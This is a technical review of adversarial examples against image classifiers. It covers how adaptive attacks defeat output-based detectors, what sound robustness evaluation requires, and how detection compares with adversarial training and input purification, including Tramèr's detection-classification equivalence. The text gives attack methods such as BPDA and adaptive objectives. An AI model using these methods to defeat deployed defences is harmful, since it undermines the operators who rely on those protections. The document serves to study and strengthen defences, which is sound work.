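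The best case for randomness is the dropout detector, which runs the model repeatedly with random units switched off. It still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They found that the attack was at fault because it combined two quantities of very different scale, so the search couldn't balance fooling the model against avoiding detection. An attack with a better objective succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

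The attack had to make much larger changes than usual, though. On MNIST their average L2 size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which Carlini and Wagner considered close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which they still considered imperceptible. They called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was "not completely broken".

The attacker needs a larger perturbation because it has to work for almost any choice of units that dropout might turn off. Such a perturbation also tends to work on other models. On MNIST, 90% of the examples fooled a second network trained on different data. On CIFAR-10, examples that transfer between networks need about four times the usual perturbation anyway, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase. Dropout removes much of the advantage of knowing the model's exact parameters, but an attacker without that knowledge can already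 do considerable damage.

Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to try again. Tramèr and colleagues studied a randomised classifier that mislabelled even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so submitting the same image repeatedly was enough to produce an error. Similarly, if a randomised detector accepts a particular adversarial example 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of accepting it at least once in 20 independent tries, unless the operator blocks the client after an earlier rejection.

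### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues tested their log-odds detector against an attack that made its examples robust to noise, and the detector still caught 71% of them. Tramèr and colleagues found that this attack produced labels that survived noise but still gave the predicted class the abnormally large lead over other classes that PGD creates. Their own attack also avoided this lead. On CIFAR-10, within the same L∞ limit of 8/255, it fooled the model every time, and the detector caught none of the examples.

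Hosseini and colleagues independently reached nearly the same result with a different CIFAR-10 network. They used 256 noisy copies per image and four noise strengths, and measured detection at a false positive rate of 5%. Noise strength is the standard deviation of the noise, for pixel values that run from −1 to 1.

| Noise strength | Unaware CW attack | Attack adapted to noise only | Fully adaptive attack |
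|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Testing with a partly adapted attack, as in the middle column, can be misleading. At the highest noise strength, a researcher who ran only that attack would have reported 88% detection against an attacker who knows about the noise.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector. They replaced the fixed test with a small neural network that reads the logits with and without noise, and trained it on examples from the new attack. It caught 62.7% of such examples, but only 1.7% after they aimed the attack at the new detector. They then repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1% of the examples from the original adaptive attack but only 2.9% from a fresh attack aimed at it.

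They conclude that nobody can use logits to detect adversarial examples. That goes further than the evidence, which comes from one dataset, one network and one small detector. Tramèr and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models may be an exception. It is hard to make one image produce the logits of another class in such a model, so their attack would probably fail there. They leave open how well the log-odds test would work on it.

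### Stable under noise and easy to flip

Yu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by requiring an image to be both stable under noise and easy to flip to another class. Their detector caught about half the examples in their own adaptive tests on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues found that images with both properties exist close to ordinary ones. Within the limits Yu and colleagues had set, their attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

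Two weaknesses in the original test help explain the difference. The attack pursued four goals at once with little control over their balance, so it may have made progress on one and neglected the rest. The software also left out a standard step of PGD that keeps the search moving when the model is very confident. As a result, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common objective and 32% with another, although the two normally differ by a few percentage points. The detector used the same unusual version of PGD to count how many steps an image takes to flip, and Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made the detector more effective.

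Later detectors were also vulnerable to attackers who knew how they worked. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Carlini, 2021) introduced a search better suited to fooling a model and a detector together. This attack reduced four recent detection defences to 0% accuracy with a 0% detection rate.

### Why combining detectors adds little

An attacker who knows about two combined detectors can search for an adversarial example that both accept, and the attack succeeds if any such example lies within ε of the original. Combining detectors can still look promising when tested on a fixed collection of examples from unaware attacks, since one detector may catch what the other misses.

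He et al. tested this on CIFAR-10 with three detectors that different groups had designed separately. Two were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and the third measured how close an input's hidden-layer values were to those of training images. The system rejected an input if any detector flagged it. Getting past all three took an average L2 perturbation of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the unprotected model. This is about 60% larger, but still only a tenth of the size of an 8/255 shift in every input value.

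Combining the detectors helped little, partly because they shared weaknesses. He et al. designed examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two. Examples that fooled either of the trained networks also fooled the hidden-layer detector more than 90% of the time and the other trained network about half the time. Examples designed against the hidden-layer detector fooled the trained networks only about 20% of the time. Some of the detectors therefore did catch examples that others missed.

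A second experiment tested a defence that comes closer to comparing outputs. This defence, for MNIST, used one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of attack. For every image, He et al. chose a wrong digit in advance and found a perturbation that made the general classifier and all the relevant specialists output that digit. The average L2 perturbation was 2.50, about 81% larger than for a single classifier.

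Adding checks can weaken a detector, because the false positives force the operator to loosen the thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues observed this with an early version of their attack on the log-odds test. The test caught 17% of the adversarial examples when it used one type of noise but only 10% when it used ten.

### What a sound test includes

Almost no defence published in 2017 came with an adaptive test, but by 2020 nearly all new ones did. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen of these defences, including a detector for speech, and found more effective attacks on every one than its own paper had used. The presence of an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and a reader has to check how the test was done.

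The test should count an attack as successful only if the model errs, the detector accepts the input and the perturbation stays within the stated limit. The detector must use a fixed threshold with a known false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. They also advise against relying on MNIST. A detector that uses hidden-layer values was among the most robust on MNIST but didn't work at all on CIFAR-10.

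Researchers must design the attack for the detector they are testing. Tramèr and colleagues found that many papers had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence, without considering how to change it. Withstanding a reused attack proves little, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Automated tools have the same limitation. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors, and on two of the thirteen defences it only partly succeeded where hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. *A Few Large Shifts* and Wan and Yang report detection rates against AutoAttack, so their results are for an attack that wasn't designed for the detector, however strong that attack is against the model.

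The attack also needs an objective for which a better value always means a more effective attack. One of the thirteen papers, which proposed a separate detector for each class, seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. But its attack tried to pass the detectors for every incorrect class, which wasted much of the perturbation, because only the detector for the predicted class could reject the input. With a corrected objective, robust accuracy at a false positive rate of 5% fell from 30% to 11%.

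A complete test includes attackers who can't see inside the model, even if the detector already withstands attackers who can. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) explain why in *Beware the Black-Box*. Attacks such as PGD follow the model's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. Some defences, such as rounding, make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking). An attack that doesn't need the gradient may then succeed where PGD fails.

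Mahmood and colleagues tested the log-odds detector against attackers who could only query the system and train a substitute model on its answers. On average, the detector stopped 19.3 percentage points more of the attacks than an undefended model did on CIFAR-10, but only 2.3 points more on FashionMNIST. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that a detector can hinder a less informed attacker even if it fails completely against a fully informed one. One reason is that a rejected query gives the attacker no label to train the substitute on.

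### Signs of a weak test

A weak attack and a robust detector both produce high detection rates, so readers need other evidence to tell them apart. A useful check is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace the image with a legitimate one of another class, which the detector has to accept nearly every time. If the attack still often fails, the attack is flawed. Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in a paper whose attacks couldn't reduce accuracy on MNIST to zero even at an L∞ limit of 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey image.

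Other warning signs come from comparing attacks with each other:

- Two standard objectives give very different success rates, as in Yu and colleagues' tests.
- An attack that uses no gradients does better than one that does, which points to gradient masking.
- Running the attack for more steps, or from more starting points, keeps raising its success rate, which means that the original attack stopped too early.
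- The only attacks by an informed attacker are ones carried over from a substitute model. These typically succeed less than half the time even against weak defences, so they can't disprove a modest claim.

Readers cannot make these checks when a paper reports little more than a single detection rate. Published code helps because other researchers can run the missing tests themselves. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they examined because those detectors had no public code.

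A defence that uses more computation is not necessarily more robust. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested defences that run an optimisation for each input when the model is in use. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed defence, and some weakened the underlying model. Croce and colleagues added steps for such defences to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which cautions that the checklist's items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of them.

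The evidence is more convincing for the detector with one network per class. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its robust accuracy to 11%, then doubled the number of attack steps and started the search from ten different points. Accuracy fell by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, so they judged that a better attack was unlikely to lower the figure much further, though they had no proof.

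## Choosing between detection, adversarial training and modifying the input

Most output-based detectors fail against attackers who know about them, so an operator has good reason to consider the two main alternatives. Adversarial training changes the model so that it labels attacked inputs correctly. Input modification cleans every input and returns the model's label for the cleaned version only. Both methods always give the user an answer, whereas a detector sometimes withholds it.

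### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that keep the loss L, a measure of the model's error, low on the training images. Adversarial training keeps the loss low on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within ε. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

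min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and f(x + δ; θ) the model's output. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to withstand that attack. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. One round of training then has four steps:

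1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random perturbation within ε to each.
2. Find the direction in which each pixel value increases the loss, move it a small step α that way, and trim the total change to within ε: δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε ).
3. Repeat step 2, often ten times in all.
4. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using their correct labels.

In adversarial training, each new round of attacks targets the latest version of the model, so the attacks keep adapting to the defence. Training a detector on a fixed collection of adversarial examples does not include such attacks.

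Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training with ten attack steps takes roughly 11 times as much as ordinary training. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) used three attack steps instead of ten, which reduces the factor to about four.

A common variant called TRADES splits the loss into two parts:

loss = L( f(x), y ) + β × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

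The KL term measures how much the model's outputs on the original and attacked images differ, and the developer has both images during training. A larger β gives more weight to robustness and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that a larger β did not improve robustness on CIFAR-10 over the range tested. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%.

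### Current robust accuracy and what it costs

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset under an L∞ limit. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Limit | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Shortfall against the best ordinary model |
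|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 5.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 12.2 points |

Robust models have lower clean accuracy partly because they often don't use the most accurate network designs. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of all the robust models was 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points.

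The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their model is almost as robust as the leader and about two points more accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

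Much of the recent improvement comes from generated training images. Wu, Song and colleagues trained one of their smaller models on different mixtures of real and generated data. With only the real CIFAR-10 images, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. These figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8% when 90% of the mixture was generated images from a pool of 50 million. Pan, Tang and colleagues suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that such images may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

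Training the larger model took a lot of compute. Wu, Song and colleagues ran 10,000 epochs at 3.18 batches a second, with 1,024 images per batch. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, training took about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. This excludes the time spent generating the 50 million images. Other robust models need much less compute. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), robust training of a smaller version of CLIP took about ten hours on one A100 graphics processor, and a larger version took six days on four.

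In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with more computing power. They estimate that human accuracy on attacked images levels off at about the same point, because some perturbations within the allowed limit change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

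These figures are more informative than a detector's score against AutoAttack, because an adversarially trained model has no separate detector or filter, so an attack on the model tests the entire defence. The figures are still only upper estimates, since a stronger attack could lower them.

These figures are also averages. Jung and Szyller looked for inputs on which a model is less robust by changing the labels of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images they expected to lie near a class boundary. After adversarial training, they took the images for which the model had learned the false label and tried to restore the true one with a perturbation of up to 8/255. They succeeded on 91.1% of these images, compared with 36.8% for ordinary attacks on correctly classified images. The test is harsher than a normal attack, because the rest of the training data pushes the model towards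 the true class for these images, but it shows that a model can be far more fragile on some inputs than its average suggests.

### Cleaning the input with filters

The filters that feature squeezing uses to make altered copies can also defend a model without a detector if the operator keeps the model's label for the filtered image. With a 2 × 2 median filter, Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model labelled 77% of attacked images correctly, compared with 2% without the filter, though the attacks were not designed to defeat it. Accuracy on legitimate images fell by 5.6 points because the model had to classify blurred versions of them. A detector mostly avoids this loss by returning the prediction for the original image whenever it accepts the input.

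JPEG compression removes fine detail that people hardly notice, along with some of the attacker's perturbation. The effect can be modest. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which very heavy compression, at quality 10 out of 100, undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a perturbation of 16/255.

Image quilting rebuilds the input image from small patches of clean images. For each position it chooses a stored patch that resembles the input and fits the neighbouring patches. None of the attacker's pixels remain in the result, but the attacker can still influence which patches the method selects.

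A trained network can do the cleaning too. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, trained one to turn attacked images back into clean ones. This raised the classifier's accuracy from near zero to an average of 72% on standard attacks such as PGD and CW. Those attacks targeted only the classifier, so the result is little evidence of how well the defense would work against an attacker who also knows about the cleaning network.

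Rounding, JPEG and quilting all mask the gradient. Attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the image through the real filter, but calculate the gradient as if the filter had returned the image unchanged. This works if the filter's output stays close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that this is true of blurring and JPEG, so BPDA remains effective against them.

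*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. When the attacker didn't know it, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. An adaptive attack removed most of this apparent protection, reducing accuracy to 8.3% with JPEG and 12.1% with noise. The uncertainty is considerable, with a range of 1.7% to 16.7% for JPEG, and the inputs were for an AI agent rather than a simple image classifier.

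### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. To purify an input, the defender first adds enough noise to drown the attacker's perturbation:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × random noise

The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The number a is close to 1 for light purification and falls as the purification strength t* increases. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports results for DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, at three strengths against PGD attacks on ImageNet.

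| Strength t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) explains why the middle setting works best. Some of the perturbation survives at 0.2, while the noise at 0.4 also destroys the features that identify the object, so the diffusion model may rebuild the image as something else. Even a successful purifier seldom recovers the original image. In the tests reported in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, purification mostly smoothed perturbations into a weaker form.

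Purification at first seemed to match or beat adversarial training, partly because two purifiers were tested with BPDA, an attack poorly suited to diffusion models. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that DiffPure's original paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The two later purifiers, tested with BPDA, scored 88% and 89% at a limit of 8/255, compared with 75% for the best adversarially trained model. BPDA computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, but a diffusion purifier changes even a clean image considerably, so the attacker gets a misleading gradient.

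A sound attack has to calculate the gradient through the whole purification process, which can take several hundred steps. The DiffPure paper made this feasible with the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient indirectly. According to *NADD* (2026), that method can overstate robust accuracy. The process is also random, so the attacker has to average over repeated runs. *NADD* used 20 runs and tested only 512 images because the attack requires so much computation.

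*Keep It Real* (2025) gives an example of how much a defence's measured accuracy depends on the attack. An attack that estimated the gradient with a separate network left a diffusion-based defence at 69% accuracy. A 100-step PGD attack reduced it to an average of 28.1% over the last 50 steps, with a low of 21.9%. These percentages cover only images that the model classified correctly without an attack. Across all images, the 28.1% becomes 19.9%. The PGD attack took two days on two A100 processors, so few researchers are likely to run it thoroughly, and high published scores for purifiers call for particular caution.

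### The filter against adversarial training on MNIST

Xu and colleagues compared their 1-bit filter directly with adversarial training on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. They used the filter to clean the input and didn't reject anything. Against FGSM at ε = 0.3, the filter gave 93.03% accuracy, slightly more than the 92.38% of a model trained on FGSM examples of that same size. A model trained with PGD did better than the filter at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.4, beyond the 0.3 used in training, the order changed dramatically:

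| Defence | Accuracy at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1-bit filter | 87.60% |
| PGD adversarial training | 14.84% |
| Both | 94.21% |

This doesn't show that the filter is the stronger defence. The attacker of the adversarially trained model used that model's own gradients, and so took the defence fully into account, while the attacker of the filtered model ignored the filter. The 94.21% has the same problem, since the attacker accounted for the training but not for the filter.

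The choice of ε also favours the filter. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained to withstand changes of 0.3 to withstand changes of 0.4, whereas a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 still prevents changes of 0.4 from flipping any pixel below 0.1 or above 0.9. An attacker who knows about the filter would target the grey pixels between those values, found along the edges of pen strokes, because the filter turns a small change that crosses the cutoff into a complete switch between black and white.

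Xu and colleagues describe an extreme version of this. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey square, but the filter would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues therefore don't propose the filter as a defence on its own. Warren He and colleagues later defeated rounding alone on nearly every digit they tried, but they didn't limit how much each pixel could change. The filter's accuracy against an informed attacker at ε = 0.4 is therefore still unknown.

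### The three defences side by side

| | Output-based detection | Adversarial training | Input modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | A label or a rejection | Always a label | Always a label |
| Retraining the model | No | Yes, at about 11 times the usual cost with ten attack steps | No, but purification needs a trained diffusion model |
| Cost per input | 4 model runs for feature squeezing, dozens or hundreds for many noise tests | 1 run, often of a large model | 1 run plus a cheap filter, or up to several hundred purification steps |
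| Harm to legitimate inputs | About 5% rejected by feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 | 5.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet for the leading models | 5.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a median filter |
| Evidence against informed attackers | Most detectors caught few or none of the attacks | About 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 72% on ImageNet | Accuracy fell to 8% with JPEG and about 20% with a diffusion purifier |

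On CIFAR-10, the three defences harm a similar number of legitimate inputs. Out of a million legitimate images, feature squeezing would reject about 49,000, a median filter would cause about 55,000 extra mistakes, and the leading adversarially trained model would make about 59,000 more mistakes than the best ordinary one. A rejection is visible, so the operator can follow it up, but a user can't tell which labels are wrong.

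An operator who can retrain the model and expects attackers to know about the defense should start with adversarial training, the only one of the three that keeps substantial robust accuracy under strong attacks. An operator who can only query someone else's model can't retrain it but can still use filters and detectors, mainly as protection against attackers who don't know about them.

### When a rejection does harm

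Rejection works best when there is something sensible to do next, such as asking a person to check the input or switching to a safe fallback. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are real. If p is the share of alarms caused by successful attacks, rejecting those inputs pays off on average when

p × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a rejection

In the earlier example with 100 attacks per million inputs, about one alarm in 580 was real. Rejecting every flagged input would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than 580 times as much harm as a rejection. That is plausible for a large cheque that a clerk can review in a minute, but not for an app that sorts holiday photographs. The required ratio is lower if the detector also catches some of the model's ordinary mistakes.

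Some tasks have no safe way to reject an input. Morimoto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a tampered stop sign. If the car discards the image, it drives past the sign. If it stops after every alarm, an attacker can tamper with a speed limit sign to make the car stop in traffic. The car needs to identify the original sign. Methods that guess the original label after an alarm can help, but only if the detector catches the tampering.

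The speed limit sign example also shows that an attacker may want the detector to reject an image. Causing a rejection is much easier than evading the detector, because any perturbation that makes the two outputs disagree is enough. Feature squeezing caught at least 98% of CW examples on CIFAR-10, so someone who can run that attack can get almost any image rejected. Attackers can use standard attacks to block legitimate content more reliably when the detector is better at catching those attacks.

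Human review has a similar weakness. If checking an alarm takes 30 seconds, an attacker who sends 10,000 inputs designed to trigger alarms can take up 83 hours of staff time, which could delay the review of a real attack. Blocking the client doesn't help when the attacker has altered something that belongs to someone else, such as a road sign.

### Combining defences

A detector or a filter acts outside the model, so an operator can add either to an adversarially trained model. The benefit depends on the attacker. Suppose attacks fool the model on 25% of inputs. A detector that catches 80% of these successful attacks leaves 5% of inputs both misclassified and accepted. If an attacker who knows about both defences lowers the detection rate to 3%, that figure rises to about 24%, and the operator still has to deal with false alarms.

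Some additions to adversarially trained models have brought small gains. *MeanSparse* (2024) replaces hidden-layer values close to their average with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points. On ImageNet the gain for one of the leading models was smaller, from 61.42% to 61.78%. Models with this addition lead all the RobustBench rankings that Bunzel examined, including the three in the earlier table.

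Another combination, MixedNUTS by Bai and colleagues, blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one to try to recover clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, it came closest to the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, falling 4.27 points short.

Adding a component to a model can also make it look more robust than it is. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a second classifier that compares an image's hidden-layer values with typical values for each class. Those typical values depend partly on the first classifier's predictions, so a tiny change to the input can shift them abruptly, which disrupts gradient-based attacks. Wang warns that a naive test would give a false sense of security. Wang proposes a test that also attacks several substitute models, including the original classifier alone, and uses whichever adversarial examples work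 best. The second classifier still improved robustness under this test.

Other additions have weakened the model, including some of the per-input optimisations that Croce and colleagues tested. This may be because the extra step produces images unlike those the model was trained on. An operator should therefore compare the combined system with the adversarially trained model alone, using an adaptive attack on each at the same ε.

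Combining many views of an image is no substitute for adversarial training either. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence that gives a model noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and merges the predictions from its hidden layers. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had appeared to be 62% because the randomness and merging hid the gradient from standard attacks. Adaptive attacks reduced it to 11%, compared with the 44% that *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports for Madry and colleagues' early adversarially trained model. An earlier version of the evaluation understated the defence's robustness because a software bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit.

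## Checking whether a claimed detection rate is plausible

Most readers of a paper can't do the expert work of designing a strong adaptive attack for every new detector. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a much quicker check, which is to compare the figures in the detector's own paper with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers.

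Suppose one paper reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Most readers would doubt it, because in 2022 the best figure at that limit was about 79% for models trained without extra images. Now suppose another paper reports a detector that succeeds on 90% of images at a limit of 8/255. This claim is harder to judge, because detection seems easier than classification but the limit is twice as large. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter.

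### Robust risk with and without rejection

Let f be a model, x a legitimate input and y its correct label. Robust risk is the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error:

robust risk at ε = share of (x, y) for which f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ within ε of x

This is one minus robust accuracy. The original x is itself within ε of x, so robust risk includes the model's ordinary mistakes.

For a system that can also reject inputs, Tramèr counts errors differently:

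robust risk with detection at ε = share of (x, y) for which f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor "reject" for some x̂ within ε of x

A system that can reject inputs succeeds on an input only if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version. Rejecting the original counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would have zero risk.

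### Turning a detector into a classifier

Take a detector with clean error α and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr's theorem turns it into a classifier that never rejects, with clean error of at most α and robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an incoming input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
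3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, the original is 10, its true label is "truck" and ε is 4. The detector labels everything from 9 to 11 "truck", rejects everything else from 6 to 14, and labels numbers above 14 "frog". An attacker moves the input to 12, which is ε/2 away. The detector rejects 12, so the classifier searches from 10 to 14. Every accepted input in that range has the label "truck", so the classifier returns the right answer. The guarantee only covers changes of up to ε/2, because if the attacker had moved the input to 13, the search would have run from 11 to 15 and might have found a "frog" at 14.5.

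The general proof follows the same lines. Take an original x on which the detector is robust at ε, and an attacked input x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different accepted input x′, but by the triangle inequality

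d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x, and the detector must label it correctly. The classifier can therefore fail only on originals where the detector already fails. Its clean error is no higher than the detector's because it copies the detector's label on every original that the detector accepts.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so the receiver can notice or repair errors. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid words are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the receiver sees an invalid word and knows there was an error. To repair the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid word. That works for 001, which is closer to 000, but not for 011, which is closer to 111. The code can therefore detect up to two errors but correct only one. In the theorem, legitimate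 inputs correspond to valid words and the attacker's perturbation corresponds to noise.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 yields a detector whose robust risk with detection is at most β at ε. The detector searches all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the classifier labels differently from the input. If it finds one, it rejects the input. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label.

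Suppose this detector accepted an attacked input x̂ within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. Then the classifier would give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x in the first place.

Going in this direction lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a legitimate image only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255. Used as a detector for attacks of up to 16/255, it would reject at least 18% of legitimate images.

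The proof of the converse works for L2 and L∞, where there is always a point halfway between two inputs. Tramèr states the converse for any distance measure, but it fails for L0. With an L0 limit of one pixel, half the limit allows no change. The converse would then imply that every ordinary classifier can be turned into a detector that withstands one-pixel attacks, which is false.

Proven limits on classifiers carry over to detectors as well. Tsipras and colleagues showed that on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance. By the theorem, a detector with the same clean accuracy faces the same limit at twice that distance. (Tramèr's text has half the distance here, which appears to be a slip.)

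### The check

Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can usually work out a lower bound from three other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − clean error − false positive rate − miss rate

The miss rate (one minus the detection rate) and the false positive rate must be measured at the same threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough for the calculation. The formula adds the three kinds of error as if they never overlapped. But the detector may reject an image that the model would have misclassified anyway, so the paper's implied claim can be stronger than the bound.

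The reader then looks up the best robust classifier for the same dataset and distance measure, at half the detector's ε. If the bound is far above that classifier's accuracy, either the detector's designers have made an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or they tested the detector with attacks that were too weak.

Tramèr's main example is the detector from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram et al., 2020). On CIFAR-10, the model had 5% clean error. Against adaptive attacks with an L2 limit of 4.0, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The bound is therefore 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at an L2 limit of 2.0. He concluded that a stronger attack could probably break the detector, even though its designers had tested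 it with an adaptive attack.

The same detector's MNIST result, a miss rate of at most 5% against attacks with an L2 limit of 8.9, is even less plausible. That limit is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a digit with a genuine image of another one.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers better than the state of the art at the time. The table shows the five whose methods came up in earlier sections. The last column gives the accuracy of the classifier he used for comparison.

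| Detector | Dataset | ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel's early methods | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Dropout with hidden-layer closeness | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Noise plus flipping | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

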